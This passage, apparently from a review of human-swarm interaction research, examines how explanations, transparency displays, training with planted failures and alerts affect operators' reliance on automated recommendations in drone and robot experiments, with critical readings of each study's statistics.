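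As the convoy approached a hazard, RoboLeader suggested a detour, and the participant either accepted it or kept to the planned route. Once participants acknowledged a suggestion, the simulation paused until they decided. Each participant completed three half-hour missions, each with four right suggestions and two wrong ones. Participants also watched camera feeds for threats and answered the commander's questions.

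A third of the participants saw only the suggestion. Another third also saw a reason for it, such as a possible bomb. The rest saw the suggestion, the reason, and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report on which the reason was based.

Wright and colleagues treat accepting a wrong suggestion as complacent behaviour. In the terms used earlier, it is automation bias.

### A short reason that helped

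Sixty people aged 18 to 32 completed the first experiment, 20 with each kind of message. The map showed hazards on the planned route but not on the detour.

| | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Right decisions, out of 18 | 14.10 | 15.70 | 14.70 |
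| Trust rating, from 12 to 84 | 58.55 | 54.40 | 61.60 |

The reason alone cut how often participants accepted wrong suggestions by almost two thirds (p = .001), and they rejected hardly any more of the right ones. It made them better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, not just more suspicious, since d′, which measures this ability, rose from about 1.4 to 2.2 when calculated from these averages.

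This is a large benefit from a few words, especially since every participant already had all the information needed to choose the right route. The stated reason may have helped them find the relevant information. Suppose the commander has reported that a suspected bomb is gone, but RoboLeader still suggests a detour. A participant who sees only the suggestion must work out which hazard prompted it and whether any recent message mentioned that hazard. If the suggestion includes the words "potential IED" (an improvised bomb), the participant knows which message to recall.

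Some participants who saw no reasons may have accepted wrong suggestions out of caution. The instructions described each detour as at least as safe as the planned route, so accepting a wrong suggestion meant a needless detour, while rejecting a right one could take the convoy into a hazard. A participant who wasn't sure whether the bomb was gone could sensibly take the detour. Six of the 20 people who saw no reasons accepted all six wrong suggestions, but the scores don't show how many of them did so out of caution.

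People decided about as quickly with the assistant's reason (about 7.5 seconds) as without it (about 7.6 seconds). Neither workload ratings nor eye-tracking measures differed significantly among the three groups.

Wright and colleagues also checked whether participants accepted wrong suggestions hastily. Accepting one took an average of 8.0 seconds when the assistant gave no reason and 6.1 seconds when it did (p = .032), which might mean that people given reasons thought less before accepting. But only 11 participants in the group with reasons accepted any wrong suggestion, compared with 18 in the group without, so the two averages come from different selections of people. The 11 may simply have been quick to decide.

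The group that saw only the reason judged RoboLeader's suggestions most accurately but gave the lowest trust ratings. Its ratings were significantly lower than those of the group that also saw the age of the report (p = .029), but not significantly lower than those of the group that saw no reasons. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time for every group, so people who caught more of its errors had grounds to trust it less. A designer who chose among the three messages by trust ratings would have picked the one with the age of the report, although people who saw it accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as those who saw the reason alone.

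### Why the age of the report did harm

Adding the age of the report raised wrong acceptances from 1.14 to 2.65 (p = .016). Wright and colleagues suggest that the extra information overwhelmed participants, or that it was ambiguous, so they deferred to RoboLeader.

Overload seems unlikely, because the added information was only a number of hours and the simulation paused while participants considered it. They also reported less time pressure and frustration than people who saw the reason alone. Wright and colleagues think the lower time pressure might mean that participants had become less involved in the task. That is possible, but one would expect people with too much to read to feel more time pressure.

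The ambiguity of the message is a better explanation. A six-hour-old report may be out of date, or the hazard may still be there. Participants were not told how much the report's age should count and had no way to find out. Some may also have taken a recent report as a sign that the suggestion was sound, even if the commander had since said that the hazard was gone.

The extra information did not confuse everyone. Twelve of the 60 participants made no mistakes, and six of them had seen the age of the report. Perhaps some people worked out a good way to use it while others used it badly, or perhaps these six would have done well with any message. Researchers could test the ambiguity explanation by teaching participants how often reports of each age are false. If wrong acceptances then fell, the problem was that people did not know what the report's age meant.

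### Knowing what lies on the other route

In the second experiment, with 60 other people, the map showed hazards on both routes. The reasons were much longer, listing the events on each route and how much weight RoboLeader had given them.

| | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
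| Right decisions, out of 18 | 13.20 | 13.30 | 13.40 |
| Seconds per decision | 10.9 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

This time the kind of message made no significant difference to how often participants accepted wrong suggestions or how many right decisions they made. Participants who saw no reasons already rejected five of the six wrong suggestions, which left little room for improvement. They also rejected almost a third of the right suggestions. Reasons could have helped a great deal there but did not, even though they showed how RoboLeader had compared the two routes.

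The operators' own knowledge of the detour seems to have mattered more than RoboLeader's reasons. Among operators who saw no reasons, those who knew the hazards on both routes accepted 17% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 54% in the first experiment. They also rejected 31% of the right ones, compared with 7%. Knowing more about the detour made operators more likely to refuse it but not much better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Their d′ was about 1.5, compared with 1.4 in the first experiment.

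Wright and colleagues conclude that giving operators more information about their surroundings may reduce some of the harm done by confusing explanations. This is plausible for suggestions that operators wrongly accepted, but those they rejected are evidence against it. The experiments also differed in difficulty as well as in what participants knew. Choosing between two hazardous routes is harder than checking whether one hazard has cleared, so a d′ of 1.5 may reflect better judgment on a harder task.

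The longer explanations had some drawbacks. Participants took longer to accept correct suggestions when they saw reasons (p = .018), probably in part because they had more to read. Those who saw the age of the report as well as the reason found about 40 threats on the camera feeds, compared with 48 for those who saw the reason alone (p = .052). Workload ratings did not differ significantly. Participants' pupils were slightly smaller when they saw reasons (p = .045), which can be a sign of less mental effort.

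Individual differences also mattered more than in the first experiment. Before the missions, participants completed a questionnaire meant to measure their likely complacency with automation. Among participants who saw reasons, low scorers rejected more of the wrong suggestions than high scorers did, while without reasons the two groups rejected about the same number. But high scorers also rejected more of the right suggestions and rated RoboLeader as less trustworthy, which would be unexpected of complacent people. They may have been less able to use the explanations, rather than more willing to accept RoboLeader's suggestions.

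### Two plans for every mission

IMPACT stands for Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies, where "UxV" means any type of unmanned vehicle. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* reports an experiment in which participants directed a mixed group of these vehicles through a computer interface. For every mission, the system offered a top recommendation and a secondary one. Each participant worked with all three levels of transparency, whereas each RoboLeader participant saw only one kind of message.

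A participant who rejected the top plan had another one ready to use, which makes it easier to reject a bad recommendation than when the operator has to devise an alternative. The operator can also compare the plans and ask why the system prefers one. But if both plans are poor, choosing the better one is at best a partial success. An experiment in which one of the two is always right can't show whether people would notice that both were poor.

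*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, reports that participants accepted more correct plans and rejected more incorrect ones as transparency increased. A similar experiment also found more correct responses. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) add in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that these benefits in vehicle tasks came without longer decision times or a higher workload.

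The highest level told participants what the system was unsure about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Tatasciore and colleagues report that this can help, particularly by leading people to accept more correct plans. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found that adding information about uncertainty to a display did not raise trust further. The purpose of showing uncertainty is to help people decide, so this finding is not a reason to leave it out. A statement of doubt might be expected to leave trust unchanged or lower it.

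Operators may find uncertainty about fog easier to use than the age of RoboLeader's reports because the uncertainty concerns a particular part of the plan. If speed hardly matters on a mission, the operator can ignore the fog. If the recommended vehicle is only slightly faster than the other, the operator knows that fog could make it the slower one. The operator can't tell from a report's age what might be wrong or whether it matters.

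### One wrong recommendation on the screen

Tatasciore and colleagues used a similar choice between two vehicles, and their task shows how a system's stated reason can expose its error. Suppose the system has to send either a drone or a boat to search a bay. Travel time counts for 80% of the decision, and fuel and how easily others could discover the vehicle count for 10% each. The drone would normally take 10 minutes and the boat 13, but a headwind on the drone's path raises its time to 15, so the boat is the better choice. The system doesn't account for the wind and recommends the drone.

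The simpler display shows that the system recommends the drone and that travel time matters most. The times of 10 and 13 minutes appear to support the recommendation. To find the mistake, the operator has to notice the wind symbol on the drone's path, add 5 minutes to the drone's time and compare the times again. Nothing indicates that this part of the calculation needs checking more than any other.

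The fuller display has a bar for each vehicle's travel time, with a symbol above the bar for every condition the system took into account. The drone's bar shows 10 minutes and has no symbol, so an operator who compares the bar with the map can see that the system left out the wind.

The same display also makes the wrong vehicle look like the right choice. The drone's bar is shorter than the boat's, and a green border marks the drone as the better of the two. An operator who reads the explanation without looking at the map may become more confident in the drone than someone who saw no explanation. Operators can detect the error from the missing symbol only if they know the symbol should be there.

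An operator who finds an omission also has to check whether it changes the recommendation. If the wind added only 2 minutes, the drone would take 12 and still beat the boat, so the recommendation would be right despite the incomplete reasoning. Tatasciore and colleagues put harmless errors like this into a tenth of their correct recommendations so that participants could not simply reject the plan whenever they found a mistake.

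### More right advice accepted

In a test of the two displays, 131 students each completed 100 missions with the simpler display and 100 with the fuller one. The system's recommendations were right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw the system's confidence in each recommendation. The results below are for the other 64.

| | Simpler display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 85% | 91% |
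| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| d′ | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Seconds per right decision | 11.9 | 10.7 |
| Trust rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.29 | 2.58 |

The fuller display helped people tell right advice from wrong, but almost all of the benefit came from accepting more of the right advice. Correct decisions rose from about 82 per 100 missions to between 86 and 87, and rejecting more wrong advice added only 0.25 correct decisions per 100 missions. Across all 131 students, the display had no significant effect on how many wrong recommendations they rejected.

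Tatasciore and colleagues describe the students as more biased towards agreeing with the system when they had the fuller display. This may have been an improvement rather than overreliance. On the standard model behind d′, students with the simpler display would have been right most often by accepting about 93% of the right recommendations and rejecting about 61% of the wrong ones. They accepted 85% and rejected 72%, so they were too sceptical. With the fuller display, they accepted 91% and rejected 73%, close to the best balance of about 94% and 72%. But if a wrong acceptance did much more harm than a wrong refusal, they should have used their improved ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones to reject more wrong ones instead.

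The advice also helped less than its 75% reliability might suggest. During practice missions without the system, this group chose the right vehicle 84% of the time, about as often as with the system's advice on the simpler display, although they took two seconds longer without it. The comparison is rough because there were only 20 practice missions and they came first.

Students who saw the system's confidence were no more accurate overall than those who did not. The label "highly confident" meant that a recommendation had a 90% chance of being right, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. Students rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations with the lower label but only 64% with the higher one. This was reasonable, because accepting every highly confident recommendation would have been right 90% of the time. Students made the right choice on about 86% of these missions with the simpler display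 and 90% with the fuller one, so checking the recommendations did not improve their accuracy there, even with the fuller display.

The wider evidence is mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made people reject fewer wrong recommendations and become worse at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. Tatasciore's group has found benefits more consistently. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) based its sample size on the average improvement in accuracy across the group's earlier studies, which was a modest 0.43 standard deviations. Most of the participants in this research were students who had practised for less than an hour.

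Explanations may also help least when errors are rare. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues told participants before each set of missions how reliable the system would be. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary, greater transparency helped people reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high. People who expect good advice may not read the reasons closely. This finding counts against Hussein and colleagues' view that transparency is especially important in a very reliable swarm, or at least suggests that displaying the reasons isn't enough to make operators examine them.

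### Whether explanations persuade

Research on AI advice outside robotics suggests that an explanation can make advice more convincing without making it easier to judge. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations led people to follow advice more often but did not help them distinguish right advice from wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also reports that explanations do not reliably improve calibration and can increase overreliance. In one example, written explanations helped non-experts detect disinformation but also led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong.

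An explanation that merely persuades people should make them accept more advice, whether right or wrong, while one that informs them should widen the gap between how often they accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. The table shows the change in each rate, in percentage points.

| What the researchers added | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A reason, with hazards shown on one route | −2 | −35 |
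| The age of the report, with hazards shown on one route | +3 | +25 |
| A reason, with hazards shown on both routes | 0 | −2 |
| The age of the report, with hazards shown on both routes | +6 | +10 |
| A fuller account of the choice between two vehicles | +6 | −1 |

On these figures, the reasons themselves either helped or made little difference, and did not persuade people to accept wrong advice. The age of the report comes much closer to fitting the objection, although its effects in the experiment with both routes were not significant. Adding it to a useful reason made wrong suggestions more acceptable, even though it wasn't an argument for accepting them.

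One explanation is that people could check the reasons but not what the age of the report implied. They could check a suspected bomb against the commander's messages, and a missing wind symbol against the map. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites evidence that reliance depends more on whether people can verify a claim independently than on whether they receive an explanation. Being able to check a claim helps operators only if they do so, which may be why the fuller vehicle display did not help them catch more errors.

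These experiments also gave participants unusually good reason to check the recommendations. The systems were wrong a quarter or a third of the time, and Tatasciore and colleagues told their students after every mission whether the recommendation had been right. On a real mission, an operator might see fifty sound recommendations in a row and not learn about a mistake until much later. An explanation could then work more like persuasion, because the operator would have little reason to compare it with the map.

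Designers can make operators more likely to check an assistant's recommendations. *Human-AI Complementarity* reports that asking people for their own decision before they see the AI's advice can reduce overreliance. This would be easy with RoboLeader, because the simulation pauses, but it might be impractical for drones that keep flying while the operator thinks.

According to the same review, explanations that compare the recommendation with an alternative also reduce overreliance, but they increase underreliance. The RoboLeader participants who could see the hazards on both routes showed the same pattern, although they had more information rather than a different kind of explanation.

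Underreliance is also common. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found it more often than overreliance in systems where people work with AI. An explanation can therefore be valuable when it persuades people to accept good advice they would otherwise refuse, as happened with the students choosing vehicles. Designers should object to persuasion when it raises acceptance of wrong advice by enough to outweigh that benefit.

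### What a swarm could explain

A single program chose RoboLeader's detours, so it could give the reason for one, such as a possible bomb. In a true swarm, a choice may emerge from hundreds of robots, none of which has compared all the options. The closest thing to a reason may be how many robots support each option and what they have reported about it.

Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, compared two displays for one person supervising four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group searched for targets and settled on one when an estimated 30% of its members supported it. A traditional display showed every drone, and an abstract one represented each group as a whole. People performed better with the abstract display, and those with different abilities performed at about the same level. Other studies that Roundtree and colleagues review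 are less favourable to abstract displays. In one, people steering a swarm to a destination while avoiding certain areas did worse with that kind of display.

An operator who could see how much support a target has could judge how close the group is to a decision, but not whether it is choosing well. A mediocre site can win because it is near the hub, as happened with the bee-like swarms. An operator who saw only that 30% of the drones favoured a site might take this as strong evidence of its quality. If the display also showed how far away each site was and how many drones had inspected it, the operator could spot this error.

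The comparison of displays did not test whether operators would notice when a nearby site won wrongly, because they were helping the groups choose, not accepting or rejecting recommendations. To find out whether giving reasons helps swarm operators, researchers could have a swarm recommend sites and make it wrongly favor nearby ones in some missions. They could then compare operators who see the distances and the number of inspections with operators who don't.

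## Training and feedback for operators

A system's stated reasons help operators catch a wrong recommendation only if the operators check those reasons, and people who have never seen a system fail tend to check it less. One remedy is to show them failures in training, where mistakes do no harm. Researchers in Berlin tried this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system, not with a swarm. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Operators could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and other readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds.

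*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) describes two of these experiments. In the first, by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, some trainees received false diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid might fail. In the test that followed, those who had received false diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. People who checked less were more likely to follow a false diagnosis, so the extra checking should offer some protection. But the training did not make people check the readings more often while the aid was reporting no fault.

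### Missed alarms and false diagnoses

The second experiment used missed alarms instead. The researchers warned all 23 engineering students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For about half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training. In the test, each student dealt with 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

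| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The percentages for the first missed fault fit 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11. The groups were small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p < .01). By the second missed fault, the group that had received only a warning had caught up, apparently because one failure during the test taught them what the others had learned in training. Training helped by teaching people this before a failure could do damage. For a swarm operator, the first missed alert might mean that half the drones have drifted out of contact.

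The training did not make students less likely to follow the false diagnosis. Overall, 74% followed it, with almost equal proportions in the two groups. Most of these students had skipped some of the readings that would have exposed the error, but a fifth had looked at all of them. Checking more would not have helped that fifth, who needed to learn what the readings meant.

What people learned therefore depended on the kind of failure they had seen. They learned to watch the system when the aid gave no alarm if it had missed problems before, and to check its diagnoses if some had been false. In the coastline example, operators would need to practise both with a swarm that splits without an alert and with one that recommends the northern inlet because of a faulty sensor.

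*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The Berlin results fit this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since experiencing certain failures during training made people check more, but their checks were still incomplete.

### Learning too much distrust

Bahner and colleagues counted how many people followed wrong advice, but did not report how often people refused good advice. Training with failures could make such refusals more common. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of this in a simulated search for tornado survivors. Twenty-eight people, some of them experienced drone operators, each supervised four or eight drones in four 12-minute missions. The system recommended flight paths whose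 quality alternated between good and poor every three minutes.

Participants rejected an average of 2.68 good recommendations when a mission began with poor ones, compared with 2.05 when it began with good ones (p < .05). They also accepted fewer good recommendations when the poor ones came first (p < .001). The order did not affect how many survivors they found or supplied.

This looks like a lasting effect of a bad start, but the timing also differed. When the early recommendations were poor, the good ones came in the second and fourth quarters of the mission instead of the first and third. By then, participants may have had plans of their own that they did not want to interrupt. A comparison in which the good recommendations always came at the same time would show whether the early failures were responsible.

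Training can also give a false idea of how often a system fails. The Berlin trainees saw the aid miss two faults in ten. If a real system failed once in a hundred times, an operator who weighed every case equally would need to see another 190 cases without a failure before the failure rate they had seen matched the real one. Instructors could explain that they had planted extra failures, but that may not be enough, because what people read about a mission planner before using it soon stopped affecting their trust in it. Showing trainees how many sound recommendations they had refused would also help.

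### A lesson in settling time

Swarm operators also have to learn what normal behaviour looks like, including how long it takes. Practice can improve this kind of judgement, as it did when people learned to give a command at close to the best moment. In a lesson, trainees could predict how long a swarm will take to settle, then see how long it took.

In a constructed example, a trainee uses a simulator in which robots stand in a row and turn on the spot. Those in the left half start at a heading of 60 degrees and those in the right half at 120. Every two seconds, each robot averages its heading with those of its immediate neighbours. The trainee first watches a row of four, which takes 14 seconds to get all its headings within 10 degrees of each other. The trainee then sees a row of eight and has to predict how long it will take. Reasoning that twice as many robots will need twice as long,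 the trainee enters 28 seconds.

The table shows what happens to the left half of the row. The right half mirrors it, so when robot 1 is at 74 degrees, robot 8 is at 106.

| Time | Robot 1, at the end | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robot 4, near the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 seconds | 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 6 seconds | 60 | 62 | 69 | 82 |
| 28 seconds | 74 | 76 | 80 | 87 |
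| 66 seconds | 85 | 86 | 87 | 89 |

The simulator pauses at 28 seconds, the time the trainee predicted, when the two end robots are still 32 degrees apart. It then continues until the row settles at 66 seconds and shows the trainee that the prediction was 38 seconds too short. On a mission, an operator with the same expectation might have sent a new command at 28 seconds instead of waiting.

The replay also shows why the prediction was wrong. A robot gets information about distant robots only through its neighbours, so the end robots do not turn for the first six seconds. A row twice as long takes almost five times as long to settle. Operators could not have learned this from the straight-line predictive display in the 2012 foraging experiment.

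The next trials keep eight robots but change which ones can sense each other. If the two ends of the row join to form a ring, the robots settle in 20 seconds. If every robot can sense all the others, they settle in two seconds. A trainee who had learned only that eight robots take 66 seconds would predict both times incorrectly.

In the last trial, the link between the fourth and fifth robots fails. Each half already agrees on a heading, so the left half stays at 60 degrees and the right half at 120 however long the trainee waits, and the correct prediction is "never". Without this trial, impatient trainees could learn to always wait, even when the swarm is broken, which would be overreliance. The trainee can tell whether the link works by watching the two middle robots, which turn by 20 degrees in the first two seconds if it works and do not move if it has failed.

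To test such a lesson, researchers could have one group make predictions before each run while another group only watched the same runs. Both groups would then predict the settling time of an arrangement they had not seen. If the first group predicted more accurately, making predictions and seeing the errors would have taught them more than watching alone.

### Training for Norwegian drone operators

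Researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment have proposed a broader kind of practice, in three phases, for operators of Valkyrie, their experimental system of surveillance drones. Operators give Valkyrie tasks such as "search along axis", and software on the drones works out the movements. In *Situation Awareness Training as a Prerequisite for Handling Complexity in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Stensrud, Simonsen and colleagues (2024) argue that instruction alone will not prepare people to predict what such a system will do.

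Trainees first learn which tasks the drones can do alone in simple, complex, stable and fast-changing surroundings. They then see how a change in the surroundings, such as civilians appearing near a military target, affects what the drones can do alone. In the third phase, they plan and run simulated missions, choose how closely to work with the drones, and receive feedback on that choice. A trainee who leaves the drones alone when they need help can see the consequences and try again.

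This training remains a proposal without results. The paper outlines an experiment that would vary the system's automation and autonomy, but not whether operators had received the training. The experiment could show how operators respond to different systems, but testing whether the training works would also require a group of operators who had not received it.

*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) starts with problems on a five-day Valkyrie course for operators. The course had a day and a half of classroom teaching, a day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Trainees managed up to three drones and took turns as mission operator, who assigns tasks, and vehicle operator, who handles launches, landings and batteries.

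The researchers used a form of hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works. In an invented example, the loss to avoid is a crashed drone, and the hazard is a drone far from a landing place with little charge. The analysts map who can give orders to whom, then look for orders that could create the hazard, such as the mission operator sending a drone on a new search when its battery is low. They then ask how this could happen. Perhaps the vehicle operator mentioned the battery, but the mission operator took it as a passing remark. The analysts could then require the software to block new tasks for that drone, and have trainees practise switching roles while a battery runs down.

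On the real course, operators sometimes misjudged whether a message was an order or a suggestion, especially while switching roles. Frequent alerts such as "new detection" sometimes overwhelmed them and made them miss other information. They were also unsure which sensors the drones would prioritise and whether the drones would continue a task. Their uncertainty about whether the drones would continue was an expectation mismatch, and it existed even though the drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when a link failed or a battery ran low.

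The analysis led to recommendations for clearer displays of tasks and authority, and for practice in scenarios with active opponents. The paper says that the resulting measures "directly improved" how well people and drones worked together, but reports no comparison with operators who trained without them. The problems come from a real training course, but it is still unknown whether the recommended changes solve them.

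The 2026 paper also warns that simulators can make operators overconfident, because they leave out some of the stress and difficulty of real flights. The same applies to the lesson in settling time, because real robots may turn slowly or lose messages. Trainees who have practised only with ideal robots might again expect agreement too soon, so they should repeat the exercise with real ones before relying on their predictions.

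### Better pictures on request

Even well-trained operators need evidence during a mission, and getting it takes time. Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, measured this delay in an online experiment with 120 people. Participants assigned simulated drones to search a park. The drones sent back blurry pictures of possible casualties, and participants decided whether each showed a person. One group could also request a better picture, which meant waiting for another drone to fly out, take it and return.

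Each participant completed two eight-minute missions with 20 targets between them, 12 of which were casualties.

| | Blurry pictures only | Better pictures on request |
|---|---|---|
| Targets classified | 720 | 656 |
| Correct classifications | 524 (73%) | 570 (87%) |
| Casualties wrongly dismissed | 83 | 49 |
| Average trust rating | 2.18 | 2.53 |
| Average workload rating | 4.14 | 4.84 |

When participants could request better pictures, they were more accurate but classified fewer targets. They also rated trust (p < .05) and workload (p < .01) higher. The tests seem to have treated each person's two ratings as independent, so the evidence for both differences is weaker than these p-values suggest.

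The number of casualties that participants correctly identified did not differ significantly between the groups, and the figures in the table suggest why. With better pictures available, participants wrongly dismissed 34 fewer casualties, but they had time to classify 64 fewer targets. If 60% of those targets were casualties, the same share as overall, participants left about 38 more casualties unclassified, roughly offsetting that gain.

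Abioye and colleagues conclude that the two groups performed similarly overall. Their combined score weights speed twice as heavily as accuracy, which suits a mission with enough rescuers to investigate false alarms. If there is only one rescue team, it may be better to classify fewer targets and avoid sending the team to a false alarm, such as a log.

Participants requested a better picture for 47% of the targets they classified, and classified 88% of those correctly. They also classified 86% of the other targets correctly, compared with 73% of all targets for the group that couldn't make requests. They probably made requests when they were unsure and judged clearer cases immediately. If the groups were otherwise alike, people without the option would have classified only 58% of the harder targets correctly. Participants classified about one fewer target for every five requests they made.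 That tradeoff is reasonable when a picture is doubtful but not when a casualty is obvious, so busy operators should be able to choose when to ask for more evidence.

The swarm did not recommend an answer, so the higher trust ratings cannot reflect overreliance on its advice. Participants may have given higher ratings because the swarm provided better evidence when they wanted it.

### Explaining what a drone thinks it has found

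Reliance is easier to study when drones interpret the images themselves. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) presents a display for emergency drones that act without waiting for approval. For instance, a drone flies lower and more slowly if it detects mist, and starts following a person if it detects one. The operator watches and intervenes if the drone makes a mistake.

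The first version opened a detailed explanation whenever a drone changed its behaviour. When the researchers showed recordings to 26 students, 83% could not understand or check everything happening at once. The second version put a few words next to the drone on the map, such as what it had detected and what it was doing. It showed the full explanation, with frames from the drone's video, only if the drone's confidence was below a set level. A blinking symbol appeared if a drone needed manual control.

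Seventy-eight online workers then each watched one of five recorded missions, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. In two similar missions, one drone correctly reported a person while another wrongly reported mist. When the explanations were short, 64% of the workers understood what both drones were doing, compared with 48% when they were detailed. Only about 16 workers watched each recording, so the difference amounts to two or three people. The result is still a reasonable reason to avoid opening several long explanations at once.

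Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. Workers answered 62.5% of questions about the situation correctly when a drone had rightly detected mist, but only 23% when another drone had mistaken an object for a person. Five of the seven experienced participants also believed a person was there. However, every recording included some form of explanation, so the study cannot show what people would have believed without one.

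The drone's video may have been part of the problem. About 81% of the workers who saw the imaginary person said that they had looked at the video or wanted to. They commented ten times that objects in it were hard to recognise, far more often than for any other recording. Some of them may have accepted the drone's claim because they could not tell whether it was wrong. Letting them request a closer picture might have helped them more than warning them against trusting the drone.

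When two drones reported events at once, only about 20% of the workers said they looked at both videos. The design study therefore recommends limiting explanations to about four pieces of information and giving priority to decisions that are uncertain or could endanger the mission. It also recommends making it easy to check whether a reported event happened. The guidelines are based on the experiment, but it did not test them.

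Hiding the details when a drone is confident is risky, because the drone can still be wrong. In one of the two similar missions, a drone wrongly reported mist but was confident, so the display left out the detailed explanation, and only two of the seven experienced participants noticed the error. A safer design might keep the text short but always include a small picture of what the drone detected, especially if a mistake would matter.

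### Reminders for pilots over a wildfire

Busy operators may also fail to notice that there is anything to check. NASA researchers built an assistant to help with this. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues tested it with ten certified drone pilots, who each supervised four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. The assistant showed a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent a message when the score changed. When the score reached 50, the assistant recommended a prepared action, such as returning a drone to base, and selected that action on the screen. Pilots could type "why" to see its reasons.

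Each pilot flew four missions of about 15 minutes, two with the assistant and two without. In one mission of each pair, a drone's battery drained unusually fast. In the other, visibility fell for all four drones. The researchers report no significant differences in performance, workload, trust or situational awareness between the missions with and without the assistant. Average trust was 4.55 out of 5 with the assistant and 4.33 without it.

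The number of pilots who acted on each problem gives a different impression.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on the failing battery | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Acted on the falling visibility | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Most pilots overlooked the battery problem without the assistant, and none did with it. A simple paired test on the number of pilots who missed each problem gives p = .008 for the battery and p = .06 for visibility. The response times understate the benefit because they exclude pilots who never responded. Workload ratings were low throughout, but a pilot who has not noticed a failing battery has no reason to rate the mission as hard. To evaluate feedback meant to draw attention to a problem, researchers should count missed problems before they look at ratings.

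Nine of the ten pilots followed the assistant's recommendations in both missions, and the tenth acted before receiving one. Only half previewed an action before carrying it out. This caused no trouble because the recommendations suited the scripted problems, but the experiment did not test how pilots would respond to a bad recommendation, or what would happen if the assistant failed to report a draining battery. Eight pilots missed the battery problem without the assistant's help, and pilots who had come to depend on its messages might miss it more often. The Berlin experiment suggests that training should include a few problems the assistant does not report.

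Several pilots wanted to see the reasons without having to ask. That might help when one drone has a problem, but Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's results suggest it could be too much information when several do. Dulchinos and colleagues plan to test the assistant in busier missions, which would show whether pilots still want the reasons in those conditions.

### When the swarm grows or shrinks

An operator's workload can change mid-mission when robots fail or new ones arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied this in two online experiments with 34 people. Participants watched seven-second clips of drones flocking across a map. One drone disappeared during each clip, and participants had to identify its colour from four options and rate their workload from 1 to 7. The first experiment, with 16 people, used 4 to 20 drones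 and changed the number by two or not at all between clips. The second, with 18 people, used 8 to 24 drones and changes of up to 16.

Small changes in the number of drones from one clip to the next had little effect on accuracy but did affect workload ratings. Participants generally rated a given number of drones as more demanding if the previous clip had shown slightly more, and as less demanding if it had shown slightly fewer. When the change was eight drones or more, these differences faded, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. Hunt and colleagues show these patterns in averages and report no significance tests for them.

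They interpret this to mean that some of the effort of watching a larger swarm lingers after a small decrease, that a gradual increase helps people adjust, and that after a large change the previous swarm no longer affects them. A simpler explanation could also be that people repeat their last rating when they barely notice a change. Suppose someone normally rates 8 drones at 3, 10 drones at 4 and 12 drones at 5. If the number drops from 12 to 10, they may answer 5 again, and if it rises from 8 to 10, they may repeat their 3. A change from 24 to 8 is too obvious to miss, so they think about the rating afresh. This would produce the same three patterns even if no effort carried over from one clip to the next.

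Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones gradually and using large changes in their number to clear any lingering workload. Adding drones gradually is sensible if the mission allows it, but large changes are harder to justify because large increases made people less accurate and some participants described feeling panicked. After many drones join, it would be safer to hold back less urgent messages for a while and avoid asking operators for a difficult decision then.

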